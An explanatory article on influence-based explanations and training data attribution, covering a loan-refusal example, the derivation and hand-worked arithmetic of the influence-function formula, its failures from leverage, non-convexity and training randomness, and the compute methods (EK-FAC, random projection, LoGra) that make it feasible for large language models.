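# Influence-based explanations of AI predictions: what they reveal about training data and why non-experts find them hard to use

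## What an influence-based explanation is

An influence-based explanation identifies the examples in a machine-learning model's training data (images, loan records, passages of text) that contributed most to a single prediction. It usually presents them as a ranked list with a score beside each one. Researchers call the wider family of methods training data attribution. The idea comes from statistics, where statisticians used it to find data points that distort an estimate. Since 2017, computer scientists have applied it to neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots.

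A refused loan shows how an influence-based explanation differs from other kinds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in a current account. A bank's automated system refuses her a loan, and she wants to know why.

The bank could tell her which input features mattered. SHAP, a widely used method, scores how important each feature was to the prediction, so she might learn that her balance counted heavily and her age hardly at all. Or the bank could give her a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have reversed the decision, such as raising her balance to $14,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed this kind of explanation with a similar example, an applicant who was refused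 a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000.

The bank's model learned from records of past loans and whether the borrowers repaid. An influence-based explanation would identify which of those records, rather than which details in her own file, pushed the model towards refusing her. One might be the record of a 34-year-old with $3,500 in the bank who stopped paying after eight months.

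These answers serve different needs. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, distinguishes why a bank refused a loan from what the applicant can do differently next time, and only the counterfactual directly addresses the second. Even that advice can fail. If the applicant saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she reapplies, and Günther and colleagues point out that a complicated model may refuse her at that age even with the full $14,000. The past loans don't show her what to do, but they give some account of where the model's treatment of people like her came from.

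### Training, loss and gradient

A model of this sort is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple loan model may have one for each feature, while large language models have billions. Training sets the parameters by trying values on the training examples and correcting them.

The correction requires a measure of how wrong the model is on one item, called the loss. A standard loss for yes-or-no predictions is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the model gave a past borrower an 80% chance of repaying, but the borrower defaulted. The model gave default a 20% probability, so the loss is 1.61. If the model had given a 30% chance of repayment, and so a 70% chance of default, the loss would have been 0.36.

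The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training computes the gradient on a few examples, moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because all the examples adjust the same parameters, a step that reduces the error on one defaulted loan also shifts the predictions for everyone else, including people who apply years later. The shift is large for some applicants and tiny for others.

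### The leave-one-out effect and the ranked list

The most direct way to measure the effect of one training example is to train the model twice, once with it and once without. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give the usual definition. Take the single prediction that needs explaining, the query, and compute:

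leave-one-out effect = loss on the query after training without the example − loss on the query after training with it

If the loss on the query is 0.36 with a certain defaulted loan in the training data and 0.41 without it, the loan's effect is +0.05. The loan is a supporting example because it helped the model towards its output. An opposing example has a negative effect because removing it lowers the loss on the query.

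The loss needs a target to compare the prediction with, and nobody knows whether the refused applicant would have repaid. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) allows the target to be any value, true or not, so one can explain a refusal by using the refusal itself as the target. Supporting examples are then the loans that pushed the model towards refusing, whether or not refusing was sensible. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls supporting and opposing examples "proponents" and "opponents", while other authors call them "helpful" and "harmful". The last pair can mislead, since a "harmful" record may be accurate.

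A bank with 20,000 past loans would need 20,000 retrainings to get all these effects exactly, and for a large language model even one retraining is impractical. Practical methods therefore estimate the effects. An influence function uses gradients to estimate how the prediction would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight (the next section derives the formula). This gives each training example an influence score for one query. Software sorts the scores and shows the top of the list, often ten items out of thousands or millions.

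The scores apply only to one model and one training run. Hammoudeh and Lowd stress that the model's design, the training procedure, the rest of the data and even the random seed can change an example's influence considerably. They also warn that related examples can have a much larger effect together than the sum of their individual effects. If the bank's records include fifty nearly identical defaults, removing any one leaves forty-nine that have much the same effect, so each may score close to zero even though the fifty together determined the prediction. Group attribution is meant to address this by scoring sets of examples.

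### Cause, similarity and copying

People who see a list of training examples next to an output can easily think it shows the examples that changed the output, those that resemble the query, or those that contain the output's words, although these can be three completely different sets.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text and looked for the passages that most influenced its factual answers. The model correctly completed a sentence about the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin with "Germany". The passage with the highest influence score was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra that mentions neither Munich nor Germany. A search for similar text would favour passages about orchestras in Munich. A search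 for copied text would be useless because the answer is so short that the search would return every passage containing the word "Germany".

The same pattern holds across about 5,400 such questions. Chang and colleagues compared their influence method, TrackStar, with two kinds of similarity search: BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and Gecko, which compares numerical summaries of meaning. They checked how often the top ten passages included one that states the fact. They also trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

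| Method | Ranks passages by | Facts with a supporting statement in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | shared words | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | similarity of meaning | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | estimated influence | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The influence method was much better than similarity search at finding passages that change the model's predictions, but much worse at finding passages that state the fact. One extra training step is a weaker test than removing a passage and retraining from the start, but the difference between the methods was large. Part of the reason for the difference seems to be that a model also learns its answers from fragments of information. When the question was where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was the biography of a Californian professor whose first name is Alemayehu. The model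 may have guessed the city from the name.

Some of the odd results come from the methods, not the model. Chang and colleagues suspect that a model learns very common facts early, so the passages that taught them produce only small gradients when a method examines the finished model. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on small models trained on Wikipedia. For facts that link two names, such as Paris and France, 66% of the sentences ranked in the top ten contained only one of the names and 19% contained both. This is partly expected, because mentions of a single name are far more common in the data. But 22% of the top sentences were verbless fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to a rescaling step in the scoring that inflates the weight of a single mention in a very short text.

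In image models too, the training images that most affect a prediction are not always the ones most similar to the image being classified. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained two models to tell dogs from fish. In the simpler model, training images had less influence the more their pixels differed from those of the image being classified, so similarity was a fair guide to influence. Similarity was a poor guide in the neural network, where some of the images that most helped it recognise a clownfish were pictures of dogs. With handwritten digits they found the reverse, a training image of a 7 that made the model less confident in recognising another 7.

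Their analysis of a simple yes-or-no model suggests that examples the model still gets wrong after training tend to have more influence than examples it handles easily. In the loan case, the past borrower most like the applicant, who defaulted as the model would predict, may therefore score low, while a prosperous borrower who defaulted unexpectedly may score high. The applicant would probably find the similar borrower a more convincing explanation.

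Similarity search takes less compute than estimating influence, and is sometimes all a developer offers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that ranks training data by how similar the model's representation of the data is to its representation of the output. The paper states that this ranking is not a claim about influence.

Copying needs a separate test from influence. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) define an exact-match test, which a source passes if it contains a given stretch of the output word for word. They suggest that a training source that passes this test and also has high influence might be described as memorised. A source can meet either condition without the other. For example, a sentence that appears in a thousand documents matches all of them,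 but removing any one would change almost nothing. The distinction matters for payment, and *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents a scoring method for image generators, cautions that scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to be paid. Worledge and colleagues also distinguish influence from corroboration, which is whether a source supports what the output says. A lawyer who checks a machine-written contract against local law needs corroboration, and the source that provides it need not have been in the training data.

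### Where the idea comes from

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, wanted to know which estimators a few bad data points could ruin. An estimator is any procedure that turns data into a number. The paper studies what is essentially an estimator's first derivative, which measures how fast that number changes when a little data is added at a given value. A more extreme value moves an average further, without limit, but how extreme the value is makes little difference to a median.

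Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, asked more concretely how a fitted line changes when one data point is removed. His measure, now known as Cook's distance, measures how far the estimate moves, and he showed that it can be calculated for every point from a single fit to the full data. One of his examples related American employment to six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. The model fitted 1956 worst, but deleting that year made little difference. The most influential year was 1951, which the usual checks would have missed. Cook remarked that it was the first full year of the Korean War. He was not convinced that his diagnostics needed Hampel's theory, and Cook (1986) wrote that in this context the influence curve might be "more of a hindrance than a help".

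Koh and Liang combined the two for machine learning. They applied Cook's question to modern models, asking what a prediction would be without a given training point. They estimated the answer with a derivative because the exact shortcut for fitted lines does not work for neural networks. One of their experiments used 55,000 images and 7,840 parameters, far more than the 24 data points and 10 parameters in a classic 1980 study, but still tiny by present standards.

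### Who asks, and what for

Koh and Liang wanted explanations partly for the people affected by a system's decisions, but most of the uses they demonstrated were for developers, such as finding wrongly labelled emails in a spam filter's data or working out why a hospital model failed on children. A developer who sees a suspicious example at the top of the list can correct or delete it and retrain the model.

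The loan applicant has no such power over a stranger's record. She wants to know whether the refusal was fair, whether she can contest it and what would change it. Günther and colleagues note that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people in her position, under certain circumstances, a right to a clear and meaningful explanation. She is a non-expert, which here means a person without training in machine learning. So is a doctor, who may know far more than the developer about the disease in question. A doctor might ask how the prediction would change if the patient's blood pressure did, or whether the cases behind it were similar to the patient's. The patient also has a stake in the answer.

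Other non-experts use the list as readers or as owners of the data. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes how much their purposes differ. Chatbot users want to know whether they can trust a source and whether they are about to plagiarise somebody. Writers may want payment, which a blanket licence could sometimes settle without tracing any single output, or they may want a reputation, which requires their name to be attached to the work. A musician whose recordings were used to train a music generator may want the same things, but the company owns the model and knows how it was built, and outsiders like her can compute only as much as the company's disclosures allow. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes this difficulty for data providers in general.

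## The mathematics of the influence score and what it estimates

The formula for the influence score comes from ordinary calculus. For a model with one parameter, a reader can do the whole calculation by hand and easily see how the result can be badly wrong.

### From removing an example to reweighting it

The model has parameters θ. L(z, θ) is its loss on a training example z, and R(θ) is its average loss over all n training examples. The goal of training is to find the parameters θ̂ that minimize R(θ).

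Removing an example is an all-or-nothing change, and calculus needs a gradual one. So the derivation lowers the weight of z by a small amount ε. Training then minimises

R(θ) − ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original problem, and at ε = 1/n the example has dropped out completely. Call the best parameters for each weight θ̂(ε). At a minimum the gradient, written ∇, is zero, just as the ground is level at the bottom of a valley. So for every ε

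∇R(θ̂(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term becomes the Hessian H (the table of second derivatives of R, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters) multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move. The second becomes the gradient on z. Rearranging gives

rate of change of θ̂ = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The loss on the query q changes only because the parameters do, so the chain rule multiplies this rate by the query's own gradient:

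influence score = ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The raised T means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Full removal corresponds to ε = 1/n, so dividing the score by n estimates the leave-one-out effect without changing the ranking.

The training gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) measures how strongly the example z was pushing on the parameters when training ended. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so reducing the weight of an example with a nonzero gradient moves the parameters. An example with a gradient of zero has an influence score of zero for every query.

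The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts the push into a change in the parameters. The same push moves them a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but only a little where it curves steeply, because there the other examples limit the movement. Koh and Liang tested the score without this factor on a model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. For a test image of a 7, every training 7 came out as supporting and every training 1 as opposing, but many of the 7s were in fact opposing examples.

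The query gradient ∇L(q, θ̂) measures how much the loss on the query changes with each parameter. A training example may change some parameters considerably and still score near zero if the query's loss barely depends on those parameters.

With the sign convention used here, a positive score marks a supporting example. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign in front because they raise the example's weight instead of lowering it, a difference that Sindlinger and colleagues also note. If two pieces of software follow different conventions, comparing their scores without correcting the sign reverses the ranking of examples.

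### Three points and a line

Take the model y = θx and three training points, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), with the loss ½(y − θx)². Least squares gives θ = 23/14, or about 1.643. The first two points lie on a line of slope 1, and (3, 6) raises the fitted slope.

The query is x = 2, y = 3. The model predicts 3.29, so the loss is 0.04. To estimate the effect of (3, 6), the formula needs three numbers:

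- the training gradient, −3 × (6 − 4.93) = −3.21
- the Hessian, which is the average of x² over the three points, 14/3 = 4.67
- the query gradient, −2 × (3 − 3.29) = 0.57

Removing (3, 6) should therefore change θ by ⅓ × (−3.21 ÷ 4.67) ≈ −0.23. This would change the query's loss by 0.57 × (−0.23) ≈ −0.13. By this estimate, the model would do better on the query without (3, 6), which makes it an opposing example.

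Retraining gives a different answer. The two remaining points fit θ = 1 exactly, so θ changes by −0.64. The model now predicts 2 for the query, and the loss rises from 0.04 to 0.50. The same comparison for all three points looks like this:

| Point removed | Leverage | Change in θ, formula | Change in θ, true | Change in query's loss, formula | Change in query's loss, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
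| (1, 1) | 1/14 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| (2, 2) | 4/14 | +0.18 | +0.26 | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| (3, 6) | 9/14 | −0.23 | −0.64 | −0.13 | +0.46 |

All three points actually support the prediction, and (3, 6) supports it most. The formula would rank (2, 2) first and (3, 6) last, as the only opponent. The estimate is also impossible, since squared errors are never negative and a loss of 0.04 therefore cannot fall by 0.13.

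### Leverage, and why the error shrinks

The error in θ arises because the formula uses the Hessian, or curvature, of the full dataset, but removing a point also removes its share of the curvature. Here (3, 6) supplies 9 of the 14 units because its x is the largest. Statisticians call this share the point's leverage. Dividing the estimate of −0.23 by one minus the leverage, 5/14, gives the exact change, −0.64.

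The sign is also wrong because the formula treats the query's loss as a straight line. The loss is a curve that falls until θ reaches 1.5, where the model predicts exactly 3, and then rises. Retraining takes θ well past this minimum, so the loss rises again. Correcting for leverage alone would make the loss estimate worse, at −0.37. The formula does better at estimating the change in the model's prediction. It gives the correct direction, although it estimates a fall of 0.46 when the true fall is 1.29.

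Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, found the same pattern in a model that classifies pictures of clothing. As they increased the size of a single parameter step, straight-line estimates of the query's loss ranked the training examples less accurately. Estimates of the model's raw output, which in that model is a linear function of the parameters, stayed accurate.

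Both errors shrink when each example is a small part of the data. Suppose the dataset contains a thousand copies of each of the three points. The leverage of one (3, 6) is now 9/14,000. If one copy is removed, the formula's estimate of the change in θ is within 0.1% of the true value, and the query's loss falls slightly, as predicted. But if all thousand copies are removed together and their scores are added up, the original error returns in full, with an estimated change in θ of −0.23 and an actual change of −0.64. Scores for single examples can therefore mislead about groups.

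In an ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so a loan model with ten parameters and 20,000 records has an average leverage of 0.0005. The formula should therefore work well for most borrowers. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) makes this argument more generally, since removing one point from a large dataset is a small disturbance. An unusual borrower can still have high leverage. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives an example in which the formula ranks one point first, but removing a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changes the prediction most. The paper adds that scores can correlate well with the true effects overall and still be misleading for extreme points, which is a problem for an explanation that shows only the top-ranked points.

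The formula's accuracy therefore depends on the number of examples relative to the number of parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested this on simple yes-or-no classifiers of images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The standard formula typically underestimated the effect. With film reviews described by 512 features, it was accurate when they had far more reviews than features, and became less accurate as they reduced the number of reviews. They corrected the formula by dividing by one minus the leverage, which takes almost no extra computation in models of this kind and brought the estimates close to the results of retraining. Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so a large dataset is weaker evidence that the standard formula is accurate for them.

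### What the formula assumes

The derivation sets the gradient to zero, so the parameters must be at a true minimum. The Hessian must also be positive definite, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Otherwise, H⁻¹ may not exist or may give a change in the wrong direction. Finally, the change must be small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate.

Koh and Liang guaranteed the first two by assuming a strictly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. This is a stronger assumption than the derivation requires. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, call it a common misconception that influence functions work only for convex losses. If the loss has several separate valleys, the formula predicts how the bottom of the current valley will move.

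Neural networks usually fail even this weaker condition. If we replace θ in the three-point model with the product of two parameters, a and b, then a = 1 with b = 1.643 makes the same predictions as a = 2 with b = 0.821. The loss is lowest along a whole curve of such pairs instead of at a single point. The Hessian is zero along that curve, so inverting it would mean dividing by zero, and there is no single answer for where a and b would go if a training point were removed. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes this as a general problem for neural networks.

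Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save computing time or because further training would make the model fit the training data too closely. The gradient is then not zero, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for an image network that was still improving after 500,000 training steps. Damping also shrinks the scores. In the original three-point model, a λ equal to the Hessian would halve every predicted change in θ. In a network with many directions, damping shrinks movement along flat directions far more than along steep ones, which can reorder the list.

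*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the inverse Hessian by measuring how the training example's loss and the query's loss vary together across many plausible settings of the parameters. This quantity exists even where the loss is flat. According to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, it approaches the classical formula in large datasets when the classical assumptions hold.

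### The question the damped formula answers

If the assumptions fail, one might expect the scores to be meaningless. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that they are mostly accurate answers to a question other than the one people think they are asking. They split the difference between the formula and retraining into five parts:

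- Retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones.
- Damping holds the parameters near their present values.
- When a network has not finished training, retraining without an example also trains it further, and the extra training changes predictions for reasons that have nothing to do with the example.
- The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
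- Software solves the equation involving the Hessian only approximately.

Across the neural networks they tested, including small language models, the first three parts accounted for most of the difference. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a quantity that has those three built in, the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of parameters that minimises

average change in the model's predictions on the training data − ε × loss on z + (λ/2) × squared distance from the present parameters

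"Change in predictions" here is measured by the Bregman divergence, which is matched to the loss and is zero when the predictions stay the same. The middle term rewards the model for doing worse on z, and the other two penalise it for changing anything else. Leave-one-out retraining gives a model that never saw the example, whereas this objective gives the present model adjusted to fit the example less well while otherwise behaving as much as possible as before.

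To compare the two, they trained five networks on handwritten digits and removed 20 randomly chosen training images, one at a time. They then correlated the formula's estimates of the change in test loss with three references. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting parameters | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
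|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty images per network is a small sample, but the contrast is clear. Agreement on ranking, which a reader of a top-ten list depends on, was weaker for some networks, at 0.52 for LeNet and 0.76 for ResNet-20.

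Bae and colleagues chose this quantity to match what the formula does, so their result shows that the calculation is sound but not that the quantity is the right one to estimate. It seems to be good enough for some purposes. They found that it can identify mislabelled examples, and a developer looking for bad data doesn't much need to know what a retrained model would have done. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the same interpretation. But a loan applicant who asks whether the bank would have refused her if a certain record had not been in the training data is asking about retraining, and the first column of the table is the relevant one for her question.

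Li and colleagues show more generally that a score depends on which behaviour is measured, how the training example is changed, and how the model is assumed to respond. They varied each of these in the clothing classifier, which is simple enough for the effects to be computed accurately. Removing an example and raising its weight produced different rankings. Rankings from the inverse-Hessian formula barely correlated with those from a single extra training step. A method whose calculations are correct can therefore do well in a one-step test, such as the one Chang and colleagues used for TrackStar, and badly in a retraining test.

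### Chance in training

Least squares gives 23/14 every time, but a neural network starts from random parameters and sees its training examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data give two different models. If one run leaves out an example, the difference in the query's loss between the two runs includes the randomness of both as well as the effect of removing the example.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how much chance affects the result. They used very small datasets, 150 images of handwritten digits and 500 photographs, so that they could remove each training image in turn and retrain repeatedly. For each image, they compared 50 versions of the model trained with it and 50 trained without it. Each set of 50 came from ten training runs, with the last five saved stages of each run counted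 as separate versions. They then tested whether the leave-one-out effect could be distinguished from random variation. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the image had no effect. Researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

With random starting parameters, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs, so for a typical pair of training image and query, the true effect was indistinguishable from chance. The test also treats all 2,500 pairings of models as separate observations, although they come from only 20 training runs, so these p-values probably understate the noise.

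Most of the noise came from the starting parameters. When the researchers fixed those and varied only the order of the data, the average for the digits fell to 0.025. But the size and design of the model mattered too. With its starting parameters also fixed, a vision transformer (a larger kind of image model) averaged 0.79.

Some pairs did show a stable effect, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for those. These pairs are hard to identify. One scoring method they tested, which compares only the directions of the two gradients, gave very consistent scores across runs on the digits even though the true effects varied. A consistent score therefore does not prove that an effect is real, and checking the effect itself requires the repeated retraining that scores are supposed to avoid.

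### Attributing a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that the effect is noisy but draw a more hopeful conclusion. Because training randomly produces one of many possible models, they propose that attribution should predict how removing an example changes the whole distribution of models. One can measure the shift in the average output, the change in how much outputs vary from run to run, or the overall difference between the distributions with and without the example.

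These questions have different answers. In one of their small regression problems, removing one data point moved the average prediction most, while removing another barely moved the average but made the predictions far less consistent between runs. They also removed random groups of examples from a dataset on the strength of concrete. Only 8% of the groups in the top tenth by change in average were also in the top tenth by change in variability. The figure was 11% for handwritten digits.

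In response to the older criticism that attribution methods fail to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining, they write that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". With single training runs of a network on the concrete data, the correlation between predicted and actual results was close to zero. It rose as they averaged over more runs and approached 90% with several hundred.

That experiment used a more expensive method than the influence function, called unrolled differentiation. It follows training step by step and keeps track of r, the sensitivity of the parameters to the weight of the example. If each step moves the parameters by η times the gradient of the average loss, then r changes as follows:

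new r = r − η H r + η ∇L(z, θ)

The last term is the example's contribution to the update at that step, and the middle term is the curvature reducing the effect of its earlier contributions. Once training settles, r stops changing, so H r = ∇L(z, θ̂) and therefore r = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). This is the same influence function, derived without assuming that the loss has a single minimum.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for training on random batches, provided that the step sizes shrink suitably, training converges to a local minimum fast enough, and the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions. Unrolled differentiation may also retain a component along those directions that the influence function misses. On the concrete data, this component hardly affected the predictions, and the two methods' estimates correlated at about 90% late in training. A second theorem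 derives the same formula by treating the trained parameters as a random draw from a distribution that strongly favours low loss.

The formula can therefore be justified for neural networks without assuming convexity, and poor agreement with a single retraining is no longer strong evidence against it. The justification still assumes that training runs long enough to settle, and many networks aren't trained that long. Influence functions also did not predict changes in variability well in the tests, and only unrolled differentiation did.

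Small average effects also take many training runs to confirm. Suppose that removing a loan record raises the loss on a query by 0.01 on average, while chance alone moves the loss by about 0.2 from run to run. For the effect to be twice its standard error, the bank would need about 3,200 training runs with the record and 3,200 without. Giving both versions the same starting parameters and data order reduces the noise. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for GPT-2, a small language model, and still needed 2,550 training runs to check 50 text passages.

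One particular model refused the loan applicant, whereas an average over possible models describes how the bank builds models. If half of those models would have approved her, part of the reason for her refusal is the random seed, and no training record can explain that part.

*MathaMAGICal* (2026) instead computes attributions for a single training run. Its retraining checks resume from a saved state of the original training and keep the data in the same order, so that randomness affects the original and retrained runs in the same way. This comes closer to explaining the model that made the decision, but it requires the developer to have kept that saved state. According to the paper, the rankings also may not hold for another run with a different seed.

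## What the computation costs and how it is made feasible

Influence is easy to compute for a small model. A loan model with ten parameters has a Hessian of 100 entries, which a laptop can invert instantly. The bank could even skip the formula and retrain the model 20,000 times, leaving out a different training example each time. If each run takes a tenth of a second, this would take just over half an hour.

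Neither approach works for a large language model. Exact leave-one-out effects for the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues used would take 365 million training runs. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill two million terabytes at two bytes each. Inverting the Hessian would take roughly 10²⁷ operations, or about 30,000 years on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

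Storing the gradients of a billion documents would take another two exabytes, because each training example's gradient has one number per parameter. Software can instead compute each gradient when needed and then discard it, but this means going through all the training data again. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one such pass costs about as much as one round of training, which often exceeds $1 million for pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a huge body of text.

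### Solving for one query at a time

Koh and Liang avoided writing out the Hessian. The influence score is a product of the query's gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training example's gradient, and these multiplications can be grouped either way. Koh and Liang first multiplied the inverse Hessian by the query's gradient, which gives a single list of numbers, s. Each training example's score is then the product of s and that example's gradient, so the hard step, multiplying by the inverse Hessian, is done once per query instead of once per training example.

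Finding s means solving H s = query gradient. Software can multiply H by any list of numbers for about the cost of computing one gradient, without ever storing H. It can therefore start with s equal to the query gradient and repeat this step:

new s = query gradient + s − H s

When s stops changing, H s equals the query gradient, as required. For example, with one parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, the steps give 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the right answer of 2. The loss must first be rescaled so that the curvature never exceeds 1.

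To save more time, each step can estimate the curvature from one randomly chosen training example. Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps ten times for their model of handwritten digits and averaged the results. The total of 50,000 steps was smaller than the number of training images, 55,000. Even a single run of 5,000 steps identified the most influential images, although its scores were noisier.

However, the whole computation starts again with every new query. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* notes that a solution may need thousands of steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. Before that paper appeared in 2023, no one had applied influence functions to models with more than 300 million parameters.

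### Simplifying the curvature

The approach that takes the least computation leaves out the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients directly, as if the loss curved equally in every direction. Researchers call this gradient similarity. TracIn, a well-known version from 2020, adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An example that strongly affected the parameters early in training can therefore still score highly, even if its gradient is small by the end. TracIn requires one gradient per training example for every checkpoint.

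Leaving out the curvature can change the list completely. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compared lists made with and without it for a model with 810 million parameters. The top passages clearly shared words with the query when curvature was included, but had no noticeable relationship to the query when it was left out.

The same paper uses an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). A neural network layer that takes in 1,000 numbers and puts out 1,000 has a million parameters, so its share of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces these with two tables of a million entries each and one correction per parameter, for a total of three million numbers. One table describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. These smaller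 tables are easy to invert, but EK-FAC ignores any curvature that links one layer to another. The paper also applies EK-FAC only to the layers that hold most of the parameters and treats the rest as fixed.

Fitting EK-FAC to a model takes a lot of computation but is done only once. Each query then needs only a few matrix multiplications. This let the researchers study models with up to 52 billion parameters, and left computing the training gradients as the most demanding step. Searching the whole pretraining corpus would have taken as much computation as pretraining, and would have had to be repeated for each query.

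For some queries they therefore searched only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes little compute, but it misses passages that resemble the query in theme and not in wording, which they consider some of the most interesting. For the other queries, they searched a large unfiltered sample and scored each passage against many queries at once. They compressed the query gradients so that hundreds would fit in memory, which let them compute each training gradient once and use it for all of those queries.

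These searches covered at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). That was a fraction of the corpus, and the researchers say they probably missed passages more influential than the ones they show. Sindlinger and colleagues also used a sample, of 5 million sentences, because scoring everything would have taken too much computation. A list of the "most influential passages" may therefore include only the most influential of the passages the researchers scored.

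### Compressing the gradients

Random projection makes the training gradients small enough to store, so they don't have to be computed again for each query. It replaces each gradient with a fixed number of weighted sums of its entries, using the same random weights for every example. With enough sums, multiplying two compressed gradients gives nearly the same result as multiplying the originals.

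TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, stores 65,536 numbers per passage. At two bytes a number, a billion documents would need about 131 terabytes instead of two exabytes, which an ordinary storage system could hold. Their own 365 million passages would need about 48 terabytes. They computed each compressed gradient once, then scored every passage against thousands of queries without filtering any out first.

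The compression can itself be a bottleneck, because each weighted sum needs one random weight per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 sums, Choe and colleagues calculate that the weights alone would take up 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGra, reduces this to about one gigabyte. A layer's gradient on a passage is built from two much shorter lists for each token, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. LoGra compresses these lists before multiplying them, so it never has to form the full gradient. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and a dataset of a billion tokens, it processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC and reduced GPU memory use by up to five times. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computation.)

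Compression loses information, and it is not obvious how much can be lost safely. *TRAK* (2023) describes a method that combines random projection with averaging over several trained models. Its accuracy rose with the number of weighted sums up to a point, then fell. Averaging over more models increased the number of sums worth keeping. The researchers suspect that a smaller projection also smooths out some noise.

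A projection that is too small can hide the examples it is meant to find. According to a theorem in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), compressing gradients shrinks a training point's influence score on its own prediction in proportion to the compression, but shrinks the upper limit on unrelated points' scores only by the square root. With 100-fold compression, the point's own score falls about 100-fold while the limit for unrelated points falls only tenfold, so the point's own score may no longer stand out. TrackStar compresses the gradients of its largest model more than 100,000-fold.

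Choe and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that damping already suppresses the directions in which the loss is nearly flat, so discarding those directions changes the damped score very little. This argument supports choosing which directions to keep, as one version of LoGra does, more than it supports drawing them at random.

### Replaying the training run

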